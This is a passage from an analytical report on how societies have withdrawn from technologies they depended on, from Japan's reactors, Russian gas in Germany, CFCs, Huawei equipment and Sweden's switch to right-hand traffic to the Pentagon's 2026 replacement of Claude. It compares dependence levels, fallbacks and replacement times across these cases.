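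Japan's withdrawal was also partly temporary. By the end of 2025, 14 reactors had restarted under stricter safety rules, and 21 had closed for good. The utilities had maintained the rest at considerable expense. Japan shows that a rich country can do without a major source of electricity for years, but it is weaker evidence that a country can give one up permanently.

### The warnings about Russian gas

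In 2021, Germany got more than half its natural gas from Russia, and gas supplied over a quarter of its energy. It had no terminals for unloading liquefied natural gas from ships. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued over whether their country could survive without Russian gas.

When Germany debated whether to stop importing Russian gas, Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemicals company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" The director of an industry-funded research institute warned of up to three million additional unemployed. Studies funded by unions and business associations predicted that a cutoff could reduce output by 6% to 12% or more. *What if?*, a paper by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, put the loss at 0.5% to 3%. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models, and the government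 continued to import Russian gas.

Russia then cut off the supply itself, reducing the flow through the main pipeline to 40% in June 2022, then to 20%, and stopping it completely on August 31. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) tracked the aftermath in *The Power of Substitution*. Two of them were evaluating the original prediction they had helped write.

Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Additional gas from other countries, chiefly Norway, made up 33 percentage points of that loss. Consumption fell by 20%, so Germany could store more gas than usual. Industry cut its use by 26%, and households and small businesses by 17%. The economy shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated, but it grew by nearly 2% over 2022 as a whole.

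Plekhanov and Sassoon describe a similar pattern across the continent in *Gas consumption in Europe during the winter of 2022-23*. Russian pipeline supplies fell by more than 70% and gas consumption by more than 20%, but the effect on total industrial production was fairly mild.

### Why a small amount of flexibility mattered so much

The extreme predictions assumed that firms could hardly replace gas with anything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if a missing input cannot be replaced at all. Moll and colleagues illustrate its importance with a simple model in which gas makes up 1% of the economy's costs. If *g* is the fraction of the usual gas supply that remains and the elasticity is 0.05, which is very low, then:

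**output = (0.01 × g⁻¹⁹ + 0.99)^(−1/19)**

With 80% of the gas remaining, output falls by 2.7%. In the table below, the results for a 20% shortfall are theirs, and the other rows come from the same model.

| Gas shortfall | Loss with no substitution (elasticity 0) | Loss with a little (0.05) | Loss with easy substitution (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
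| 30% | 30% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 40% | 24% | 0.5% |

A little flexibility prevents most of the loss from a 20% shortfall but much less of the loss from a 40% shortfall. Replacement gas was therefore more valuable than one would expect from its volume, because it kept Germany out of the range where losses rise steeply.

The model can also be too optimistic. In a comment published with the paper, the economist James Hamilton pointed out that the model assumes all workers and machines remain in use. Idle workers and machines define a recession, so the model practically rules one out. Hamilton still agreed that such knock-on effects had been limited in this case.

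Industry leaders may well have believed their own warnings, though companies that had bet on cheap Russian gas also had a financial interest in making a cutoff sound impossible. A manager whose furnace burns gas is right that it can't switch to another fuel overnight, but the firm's customers can often buy the same product from abroad. About 300 products account for roughly 90% of German industry's gas use, and most are widely traded. BASF itself made less ammonia in Germany and more in the United States, where gas was cheaper. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by almost 20%, but the rest of industry barely declined, so the feared chain reaction didn't happen.

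### Was Germany lucky?

The main dissenter is Tom Krebs, an economist who had estimated in a union-funded study that a cutoff could reduce output by up to 12% in the worst case. Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany and the Design of a Resilient Energy System*, argues that Germany avoided the worst case through government action and luck, including a mild winter and weak demand for gas in Asia. He also thinks the damage was serious. A year after the invasion, output was 4.3% below pre-invasion forecasts, a loss of about €100 billion. Real wages fell by 4% in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950.

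The 4.3% includes everything the war did to the economy, such as higher oil prices and general uncertainty, so it probably overstates the effect of losing Russian gas. But judging by the economy's growth in 2022 would understate the effect, because forecasters had expected a strong recovery from the pandemic. Even 4.3% is far below 12%, though it is above the range that Bachmann and colleagues predicted.

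Mild weather seems to have helped only a little. Krebs cites an estimate that milder temperatures explain 6 percentage points of the 17% drop in gas use between 2021 and 2022, but 2021 was Germany's coldest year since 2013. Moll and colleagues calculate that, compared with the long-term warming trend, mild weather accounted for 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours saved in 2022, or about 13%. Germany also had bad luck. Many French reactors were out of service, drought reduced hydroelectric power, and a fire closed a major American LNG export plant.

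Government spending probably mattered more. *The Green Transformation and the Costs of Market Fundamentalism* (Krebs and Weber, 2025) emphasizes that the German state bought gas at almost any price to fill storage. It also shows that Germany's net gas imports hardly changed over 2022 as a whole, because the country exported 30% less. Its neighbors had to use less gas or find more elsewhere. European buyers also outbid poorer countries for LNG. Pakistan, for example, had power cuts when it could not get enough.

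Germany's main subsidy for households helped with gas bills while keeping the incentive to save gas. Suppose a household normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the price per kilowatt-hour rose from 5 to 25 cents, raising its annual bill from €500 to €2,500. The government paid the difference between the new price and 12 cents on 80% of the household's past use, or €1,040, which left a bill of €1,460. If the household used 20% less gas, it received the same payment and its bill fell to €960. Krebs and Weber argue that this help came too late and did too little for industry. The government decided on the subsidy in September 2022, after gas prices had peaked, so the subsidy can't explain why output held up that summer.

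Some of the cost has lasted. European gas averaged about €20 per megawatt-hour in the years before 2021 and €35 in 2024. The replacement supply heats homes just as well, but German factories that relied on cheap gas will remain worse off unless prices fall again.

A calculation by Moll and colleagues suggests that Germany could have stopped importing Russian gas in April 2022, as some economists had urged. Germany finished the following winter with its gas storage about 65% full, and without the Russian gas it received after March, they calculate that the level would have been 25%. This assumes that everything else would have stayed the same, although prices would surely have risen earlier. The government also could not have known in March that an early ban would look feasible.

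### CFCs and the inhaler exemption

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and nonflammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans, and to clean electronics. American equipment that depended on them was worth well over $100 billion. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to ban almost all production, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in developing countries.

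The industry had resisted. In early March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after a new scientific assessment, the company, which was well placed to sell substitutes, announced that it would stop making CFCs. New refrigerators and car air conditioners soon used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which needed different lubricants and some redesign but did the same job. Spray-can makers switched to other propellants, and many electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning step.

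The ban applied to making new CFCs, so owners could keep their old refrigerators until they wore out and mechanics could refill them with recycled chemicals. This avoided much of the cost of scrapping equipment already in use. Rich countries also set up a fund for developing countries' additional costs, and it has approved more than $4 billion in support.

Asthma inhalers were much harder to change. They accounted for only around 1% of CFC use, but a patient can't go without one for long, and drug companies had to prove that each reformulated medicine was safe and effective. The protocol therefore allowed "essential use" exemptions for uses that were necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible alternative. Governments had to apply for specific quantities and renew their requests. The United States banned CFC versions of albuterol, the most common relief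 medicine, at the end of 2008, and the last American CFC inhalers left the market five years later. The new versions were patented, so they cost more. Insured American patients paid about $14 per albuterol prescription in 2004 and $25 just after the ban.

The exemptions let the world give up nearly all CFCs without waiting for a substitute for the most difficult use. But HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. The CFC ban also needed continued enforcement. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China.

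### Removing Huawei from phone networks

British and American officials feared that China could use equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, to spy on or disrupt phone networks. In July 2020 the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G networks after 2020 and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove all Huawei equipment from those networks. The government expected its restrictions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

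The day before the announcement, the head of the telecoms company BT said it would ideally have seven years to do this and could probably manage in five, but that moving too fast could cause outages. The government allowed seven years, so operators never had to attempt the faster schedule, and it is impossible to tell whether the warning was exaggerated. They have still missed some interim targets. The government moved the deadline for removing Huawei from the networks' core, which directs traffic, from January to December 2023, and BT had not quite finished by then.

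The United States had a smaller problem because its biggest operators used little Chinese equipment, but many small rural companies relied on the Chinese makers Huawei or ZTE. Congress passed a law in 2020 to pay for replacements. The companies' approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the program, could initially give each company 39.5% of its approved amount.

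Congress authorized a loan for the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, and most companies then had until May 8, 2026, to finish the work. By mid-June, companies had certified the work complete for 53 of 126 applications (FCC, *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report*, 2026). The FCC had given 26 companies more time (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*), and it added four more in June (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026).

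Lack of money clearly caused much of the delay, but other problems remained after full funding. In the latest progress reports, about 35% of companies had trouble getting equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. About 15% reported labor shortages, 15% bad weather, and 11% problems with permits or access to sites. The FCC rejected two requests for more time because the companies had not shown that the delay was beyond their control.

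The government has since repaid the loan from a radio frequency auction that raised $3.57 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). Taxpayers still bore the cost in a sense, because the Treasury could have spent the proceeds on something else.

### Sweden changes sides

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbors drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters opposed switching to the right, but parliament approved the switch in 1963.

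By then the number of cars had risen from about 500,000 at the referendum to 1.5 million, and forecasters expected 2.8 million by 1975. More traffic meant more junctions to rebuild, more buses with doors on the wrong side, and more drivers to retrain. Sweden had about two million cars when it switched, and the change cost 628 million kronor (about $120 million at the time). If the cost had grown in line with the number of cars, waiting until 1975 would have added about 40%, or 250 million kronor. This is only a rough guide because some costs did not depend on traffic, but delay was clearly making the change more expensive.

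The Swedish government spent four years preparing to switch traffic from the left side of the road to the right. Workers put up new signs and kept them covered until the day of the switch, while bus companies altered about 8,000 buses. A publicity campaign put the switch's logo on milk cartons and underwear, and a special vehicle tax helped pay for the work. Early on Sunday, September 3, 1967, the authorities banned most traffic. At 4:50 a.m. the remaining vehicles stopped and moved to the other side of the road, and at 5:00 they set off again.

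Drivers were unusually careful at first after Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, then rose again as people got used to the new rules. The overnight switch went smoothly, but preparing for it took four years, and Sweden could have taken much longer if necessary because driving on the left still worked.

### What made withdrawal possible

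Spare capacity was most important where the change was sudden. Japan had underused fossil-fuel plants, and Germany could draw on pipelines and LNG terminals in neighboring countries. Nobody had built these specifically to replace Japanese reactors or Russian gas, and a more efficient system might not have had them. The substitutes were also close to the originals. Norwegian gas burns in the same boilers as Russian gas, and a phone works just as well with a Nokia antenna. Replacing inhalers took much longer because the substitutes needed their own safety testing.

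A binding date helped when people also had the means to meet it. Sweden had money and a plan, while the American phone companies had a legal deadline long before they had enough money. Japan and Germany could not choose their dates. This was dangerous, but it also meant companies could not get extensions from their governments, as operators of old software often can.

Every withdrawal imposed losses, and these did not always fall on those best able to bear them. The German subsidy and the CFC fund compensated many of the people and countries affected. Asthma patients and Japanese households that cut back on heating had much less protection, partly because their losses were spread across many people and harder to see.

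These examples exclude withdrawals that governments considered and rejected as too dangerous, so they are not a random sample. They show that warnings of collapse can be badly wrong, especially when they come from firms that want to keep the old technology and assume that nobody will adapt. But all five societies kept the function they cared about, whether electricity, heating, refrigeration, phone service or road transport. Germany's success also depended on other countries having gas to sell. If it had needed to absorb the entire 41% shortfall by using less, it would have lost about a quarter of its output, according to the simple model above.

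## What levels of dependence and replacement time separate the cases?

No single figure separates the technologies that societies gave up from the ones they kept. Applying the yardstick requires a loss per day, and few of the cases have a reliable one. Even the best figures tend to measure what people lost after turning to a fallback. For example, Japan spent about $100 million a day on extra fuel to replace nuclear electricity, but doing without that electricity would surely have cost far more. The table below therefore gives dependence in whatever form the records allow.

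| Case | Dependence | Fallback | Replacement time | Who had to agree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Individual Master File | Every individual tax account; very roughly $30–160 million a day | Almost none in a failure; the old file during a migration | Planned: under 3 years. So far: over 15 | One agency, with money from Congress | Still running |
| Commonwealth Bank's core system | All the bank's accounts | The old system | Planned: 4 years. Actual: 5 | One company | Replaced |
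| IPv4 | 88% of popular websites rely on it wholly or partly | IPv6 | Planned: 5 years at most. So far: about 30 | Every network and website, separately | Still running |
| ARPANET's old protocol | The whole network, about 200 hosts | Relay machines | Planned: 14 months. Actual: 19 | One agency | Replaced |
| Credit Suisse | CHF 531 billion in assets | Rival banks, unless panic spread | A weekend, with a buyer | Swiss authorities and UBS | Sold with state support |
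| Silicon Valley Bank | $209 billion in assets | Rival banks, unless panic spread | A weekend, with a guarantee | Three federal authorities | Closed, with all deposits protected |
| Japan's reactors | About 30% of electricity | Underused fossil-fuel plants | 14 months | Nobody to close them; the authorities to restart them | Shut down, then partly restarted |
| Russian gas in Germany | 55% of gas | Other suppliers | 11 weeks from first cut to zero | Russia alone | Ended |
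| CFCs, most uses | Most refrigeration and air conditioning | Existing equipment and recycled chemicals | 8 years in rich countries, 22 in poorer ones | Governments, by treaty | Nearly complete |
| CFC inhalers | About 1% of CFC use | Exempt production | 26 years in the US | Governments and medicine regulators | Replaced |
| Huawei in Britain | About a third of mobile radio equipment | Existing equipment until its removal | Planned: 7 years. Unfinished after 6 | The government | Under way |
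| Driving on the left in Sweden | All road traffic | The old rule until the switch | 4 years | Parliament | Replaced |

### A share of users or output

No cutoff in market share separates the technologies that were withdrawn from those that were not, because both groups include technologies with a 100% share. Sweden and the ARPANET each replaced something everybody used, while the IRS still runs a file that covers every individual taxpayer.

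Systems with small shares can be just as hard to give up. Inhalers accounted for about 1% of CFC use and took 26 years to change. Silicon Valley Bank had roughly 0.2% of the total exposures in the Basel Committee's sample, and officials still decided that they could not let its depositors lose money. A cutoff low enough to explain those two cases would also imply that Japan could not give up its reactors, which supplied 30% of its electricity but were all off within 14 months.

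The rule could fit better if dependence were measured as a share of a whole function instead of one product. Russian gas was 55% of Germany's gas but only about 15% of its energy, which makes the German result less surprising. Even with this change, the rule would not fit Japan or the inhalers.

### Replacement time against tolerable interruption

A better rule is that withdrawal is possible if people can restore the function before its absence becomes intolerable. This is close to how bank regulators and contingency planners think, but Japan is a counterexample to this rule too. A modern country can tolerate a general blackout only for hours, and building new power stations takes years. Japan was able to withdraw because its other plants already existed.

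So the rule has to include the fallback. A society can withdraw a technology suddenly if the fallback provides the minimum people need until the replacement is ready. Germany met this condition because other suppliers kept its total gas supply at about 92% of normal.

Banks are the exception among the sudden cases, because a run can spread to rival banks and leave people with fewer alternatives just when they need them.

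The rule is too optimistic for planned withdrawals because it tests only whether a society could survive the change, and a survivable change can still go unfinished. The IRS can run its old file until the new one works, and networks can run IPv4 and IPv6 side by side indefinitely. Neither change requires a long interruption, yet both have stalled.

### The number of parties who must move together

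IPv4 and the ARPANET's old protocol are the best evidence that replacement is harder when more parties have to coordinate. The technical problem was similar, but one agency ran the ARPANET, while nobody runs the internet. In the other cases, the number of parties is a poor guide to how hard replacement is. Sweden switched the drivers of two million cars to the other side of the road in one night, and the CFC treaty succeeded even though it needed the cooperation of governments around the world. The IRS is a single agency, yet it has been missing its own replacement targets for more than a decade.

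Whether one body can set a date, enforce it and pay for the work seems to matter more than dependence or replacement time. Sweden's parliament could do all three. Small American phone companies had a legal deadline to remove Huawei equipment years before they had enough money. The IRS controls its computers but not its budget or the tax law that its programmers have to follow. This rule fits more of the cases, but it was chosen after looking at the outcomes, and with a dozen cases and several conditions to choose from, some combination will always fit.

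The two fastest withdrawals from heavy dependence were also unusual in that nobody in the country had to order them. Japan's reactors stopped for routine inspections and stayed closed by default. Germany's government had refused to ban Russian gas, and then Russia stopped sending it. Germany's rollback threshold was therefore well below the disruption it proved able to bear. With IPv4 and the IRS file, by contrast, the old technology keeps running by default.

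### How often countries have given up fossil fuels quickly

Twelve chosen cases can't show how common fast withdrawal is. Electricity records are more useful because they cover countries whether or not anything memorable happened there. In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) searched the records of 105 countries, which together produce over 97% of the world's electricity, for ten-year periods between 1960 and 2018 in which a country's generation from coal, oil or gas fell.

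They measured each decline against the size of the whole electricity system. If a country uses 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year and cuts coal power from 40 TWh to 10, the decline is 30%. If it cuts coal power from 5 TWh to 2.5, the decline is only 2.5%, although coal power has halved. They treated a decline of more than 5% in ten years as significant and found 147 such declines, including some that governments had only pledged.

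Only 11 of the 147 exceeded 30%. Ten were in countries with systems smaller than 50 TWh, such as Denmark, and the other was British coal between 2007 and 2017.

| Electricity system | Fastest ten-year declines |
|---|---|
| Countries below 50 TWh a year | Ten declines of more than 30% |
| Countries from 100 to 1,000 TWh | Almost all below 25%; British coal reached 30% |
| Countries above 1,000 TWh | Rarely above 10%; American coal reached 19% |
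| The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 11%, for coal |
| The world | 5%, for oil |

Fast declines were associated with small systems and with slow growth in demand. A country whose demand is growing must build more just to keep up. Many of the earlier declines followed the oil crises of the 1970s, when governments worried about imports and turned to coal or nuclear power. Switching between fossil fuels was easier because much of the infrastructure could stay. Most of the declines happened in rich countries with capable governments. Falling demand was the main cause only in the former Soviet Union.

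Britain's coal phase-out followed decades of preparation. Efforts to weaken the coal industry began in the 1980s, and by 2007 the average coal plant was 35 years old. Coal's share of generation then fell faster than the ten-year figure suggests. According to Ember's *The UK's journey to a coal power phase-out* (2024), it dropped from almost 40% in 2012 to 2% in 2019, and the last plant closed in 2024.

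Vinichenko and colleagues left out 97 declines in which the fuel returned to its old level within ten years, so their count is of little use for studying temporary withdrawals. It also covers only fossil fuels, so it excludes Japan's reactors. Japan gave up about the same share of its electricity in 14 months as Britain did in ten years. Britain had to build much of its replacement, mainly wind power, while Japan mostly ran existing plants harder.

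### How fast can a replacement spread?

When the substitute doesn't exist yet, replacement time depends on how quickly people can build and adopt it. Sovacool's *How long will it take?* challenged the usual view that energy transitions take decades. In *The history and politics of energy transitions* (2016), he listed ten that took between 1 and 16 years. Indonesia, for instance, moved about two-thirds of its households to gas stoves in three years, and Denmark went from generating 90% of its electricity with oil to generating 95% with coal in five years.

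Only one of the ten cases, Ontario's coal phase-out, was mainly about removing a technology. Ontario generated 25% of its electricity from coal in 2003 and none in 2014. The government had promised to finish by 2007, so the phase-out took 11 years instead of four. The province also invested more than $21 billion in cleaner power and $11 billion in the grid.

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) replied in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* that Sovacool had stopped measuring too early. Nine of his ten cases ran from 1% to 25% of a market, while the studies he was disputing usually ran to 50%. Grubler and his colleagues dropped two cases as unsuitable and doubled the other times to make up for the difference, which gave 6 to 32 years. The slower European transitions had taken 47 to 69 years.

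Doubling seems too much. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On the standard version, the logistic curve, the time to go from share *p* to share *q* is:

**time = [ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))] / k**

If *k* is the steepness of the curve, going from 1% to 25% takes 3.5 / *k* years and going from 1% to 50% takes 4.6 / *k*, which is 1.3 times as long. This ratio approaches two only if the technology levels off at barely more than half the market. With a ratio of 1.3, Sovacool's cases would take about 4 to 21 years to reach 50%, still much less than the European ones.

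Their other objections are stronger. Sovacool counted Brazil's switch to cars that can run on ethanol as almost instant, because such cars made up 90% of new sales within about five years. But in 2010 these cars made up only 40% of registered cars, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Several of his other cases were small markets that adopted technologies other countries had already developed.

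Grubler and colleagues also found that complicated systems change more slowly. In both the United States and the Soviet Union, replacing steam locomotives on existing railways took 12 or 13 years, while upgrading the tracks took 26 or 27 years. Each country's whole transport network, from canals to airports, took 80 years to grow. These figures suggest that replacement takes decades less when the substitute fits existing equipment.

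Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy, expects the move away from fossil fuels to take generations because of its scale. In *Energy Transitions* (2020), he pointed out that Britain cut its annual carbon dioxide emissions by 190 million tonnes between 1992 and 2018, and that growth in India's emissions cancelled this out in less than two years. Much of the disagreement about speed is over what to count, as Sovacool accepts, since a small country can change its power stations within ten years while the world hardly changes. Both sides also leave out the last part of class withdrawal, because the old technology still has half the market when the new one has reached half.

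In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves to the largest recent dataset, 1,750 national records covering 112 technologies, many of them outside energy. The median technology took 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level. On the same curve, going from 90% to 99% would take another 15 years. If the old technology disappears only as the new one spreads, removing most of the last tenth of it would also take about 15 years.

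Newer technologies spread faster. The fitted time from 10% to 90% adoption fell from 44 years for a technology first sold in 1743 to about 7 years for one first sold in 2011. Small, simple and standardized products also spread quickly, but products that replaced an existing technology spread more slowly than entirely new ones. Together, these characteristics explained at most 32% of the variation, so they can't reliably forecast how fast any one technology will spread. The dataset covers only adoption, and a phase-out may follow a different curve.

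### Why the famous cases may mislead

Successful withdrawals from a technology are easier to forget than cases like COBOL, IPv4 and very large banks, which are famous partly because they are hard to replace. Euronews (2024) listed ten OECD countries besides Britain that had closed their last coal plant, including Switzerland in 1960 and Belgium in 2016, but hardly anyone cites them as examples of how to abandon a technology. Some, such as Iceland and Norway, never relied much on coal, so they provide little evidence about heavy dependence.

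The literature can greatly overstate how often withdrawing a technology fails if people write about failures more often than successes. Suppose societies try to withdraw 200 technologies, succeeding with 160 and failing with 40. If people write about half the failures and 5% of the successes, the literature will contain 20 failures and 8 successes. A reader would conclude that withdrawal fails 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

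Scholars have made this worse by mostly studying how technologies rise. *Technologies in Decline* calls this focus an innovation bias, and *Decline processes in technological innovation systems* finds that nobody had systematically analyzed what drives established technologies out of use.

The table is also biased in the other direction. It includes five cases because people gave something up, or mostly did. Studies of adoption also tend to leave out failures. Grubler and colleagues note that India ran many programs to change household cooking fuels without matching the results in China or Indonesia. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the proportion of successes in the table can't be used to estimate how often such efforts succeed.

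Dependence is even harder to judge when nobody attempts a withdrawal. If Russia had kept sending gas, the table would probably list Germany as unable to do without it, with plenty of expert testimony in support. Likewise, the help that the Swiss authorities offered in the sale of Credit Suisse shows how much they feared a failure, not how much damage one would have done. Rehearsals, such as the ARPANET's brief blocks of its old protocol, give better evidence with little disruption.

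### What numbers are left?

The energy cases give a rough figure for how large a shortfall people can absorb. Germany got through a winter on 20% less gas, and large customers in parts of Japan cut their peak electricity use by 15% for a summer. In the simple model of the German economy, losses rise steeply once the shortfall exceeds 20%. A fallback that covers 80% of normal supply is therefore a reasonable minimum to plan for in a sudden withdrawal lasting months. That figure comes from two rich countries and one kind of product. It could be far too low for payments or medicines, and none of these cases shows how a society would cope with only 60% of normal supply.

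Replacement times fall into rough groups. Japan and Germany needed 14 months or less because substitutes already existed. Where a single company or government led the change and people had to build or install the replacement, the successful cases took from 19 months for the ARPANET to about 12 years for British coal. CFC inhalers, which also needed medical approval, took 26 years in the United States. The IRS still hasn't finished after more than 15 years, and the replacement of IPv4, which nobody is in charge of, is unfinished after about 30. Each group has only a few cases, so the boundaries could easily move.

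Official schedules need a large margin. Six of the changes had a clear original schedule and have either finished or passed their deadline. Sweden finished on time, Commonwealth Bank took 1.25 times as long as planned, the ARPANET took about 1.4 times as long, and Ontario took nearly three times as long. The IRS file has already taken more than five times as long as planned, and IPv6 about six times. Doubling the original estimate would have been enough in only three of the six cases.

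The range of replacement times matters more than small errors in the dependence level. Suppose a function is worth $100 million a day and a fallback covers 80% of it, so a sudden withdrawal loses $20 million a day. The total cost is about $8.5 billion if replacement takes 14 months, as in Japan, and $80 billion if it takes 11 years, as in Ontario. A planner who knew the dependence level exactly but not whether a substitute already exists could still misjudge the cost by a factor of nine.

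## What has happened when AI was taken away?

Several groups of users have lost AI tools since 2023, but almost all of them could turn to another model. Most of these episodes are therefore evidence about replacing one AI supplier with another, rather than about losing AI altogether.

| Event | What users lost | For how long | What they could still use | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban, 2023 | ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Microsoft's chatbot, and ChatGPT through workarounds | Supplier substitution |
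| GPT-4o, 2025 | One model in ChatGPT | A few days | OpenAI's newer model | Substitution between one maker's versions |
| Pentagon, 2026 | Claude | Still gone, after a seven-month changeover | Claude until the switch, then rival models | Supplier substitution |
| US order of June 2026 | Two Anthropic models | A few weeks | Other models | Supplier substitution |
| Outages of September 3, 2026 | Many models from three companies | About 3.5 hours at most | Gemini, some Claude models, and models on users' own machines | Partial loss of the class |

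### The Pentagon removes Claude

The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's model Claude for classified work in 2024. Analysts used it to sort satellite and drone images and to help identify possible targets. Claude also summarized documents and helped staff find gaps in supply chains, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*. Much of this work took place in the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that combines military data for intelligence and targeting.

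In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (Digital Journal, *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic*, 2026). A senior official threatened to cut the company off but conceded that "there'll have to be an orderly replacement" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

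On February 27, President Trump ordered the whole U.S. government to stop using Anthropic's products, putting at stake a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon also moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which could force other contractors to drop Claude (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, 2026).

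| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
| June 8 | 101 | The Pentagon is still testing replacements |
| August 31 | 185 | Planned end of use |
| September 10 | 195 | About 90% of classified work has moved |
| October 5 | 220 | The BBC reports that use has ended |

The removal took about 1.2 times as long as planned, a smaller overrun than in most of the older changeovers. Phone companies have needed years to take Huawei's equipment off their masts, whereas most of this change was in software. It still took months, because engineers had to remove each connection to Claude separately and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. According to Scientific American, people who have spent months learning one model's typical mistakes also have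 to start again with another's. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June.

Deadlines also varied within the military. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1, which TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) describes as earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline.

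A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on September 25 (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). By then, most of the work had already moved despite Anthropic's legal challenge.

The military kept using Claude while it prepared the replacement, much as the IRS keeps its old tax file running. Days after the order, Claude was still helping to set target priorities in the war with Iran, according to Washington Post sources cited in McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Officials had publicly called Anthropic a security risk, but they evidently thought losing Claude mid-war would be worse. If Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off that day and had done so, the Pentagon would have had to manage without it for months.

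### When did Claude leave Maven?

Accounts conflict on when the most important part of the Defense Department's switch away from Anthropic happened. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

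Several sources gave the BBC a later end date, saying the military used Claude until early October for intelligence work of the kind Maven handles, including operations against Iran, according to a summary by 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. Another summary, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), puts the end about two months behind schedule, although the scheduled and reported end dates are only about five weeks apart.

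Both accounts could be true if the last uses were outside Maven, since a tenth of the classified work had yet to move in September. Officials may also have counted a system as moved once it had a new model, even if some people were still using the old one. But Michael's timetable looks tight, because if the department was still testing replacements in June and had moved Maven "months" before September 10, it had only a few weeks to approve and install them. Michael had an interest in making the switch look easy, and the BBC's sources were anonymous, so the public evidence doesn't show whether replacing the model in Maven took about five months or more than seven.

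The 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The remaining 10% could have been obscure programs that nobody had got round to, or the ones that were hardest to do without.

### What did the switch cost?

Michael said the transition had "been great". Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). A former defense official told the BBC that these tools are not "plug and play" and that removing them would be painful. These statements can all be true, because engineers can struggle with a replacement for a few months while analysts notice little change.

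Neither Michael nor Sankar gave measurements, such as how quickly or accurately analysts worked before and after the change. Sankar's company also sells the platform, and he said that customers' ability to switch models was driving its commercial growth. Still, the claim that little was lost is believable. The Pentagon had several possible replacements, including models whose weights are public, and AI improves so quickly that a substitute arriving seven months later may be better than the original. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but they may have been comparing these new models with an old version of Claude.

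His one regret was that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He worried that any single supplier might fall behind its rivals, so he wanted to use several. Using several makes it easier to drop one but does nothing to prepare for class withdrawal. It may even make class withdrawal harder, because people will trust AI with more of their work if it no longer depends on one company.

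The military's reliance on AI grew while it was removing Claude. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analyzing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Maven does much more than run language models, but each older system that closes leaves the military with one fewer fallback. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in work they haven't run through AI at least once.

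Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. This is a vendor's claim and probably a best case. If it is right, planning that many strikes every day without any AI would take 14 teams working in parallel, or 700 people. That is not many for armed forces with more than a million members, but all 700 would have to be trained planners and available at once.

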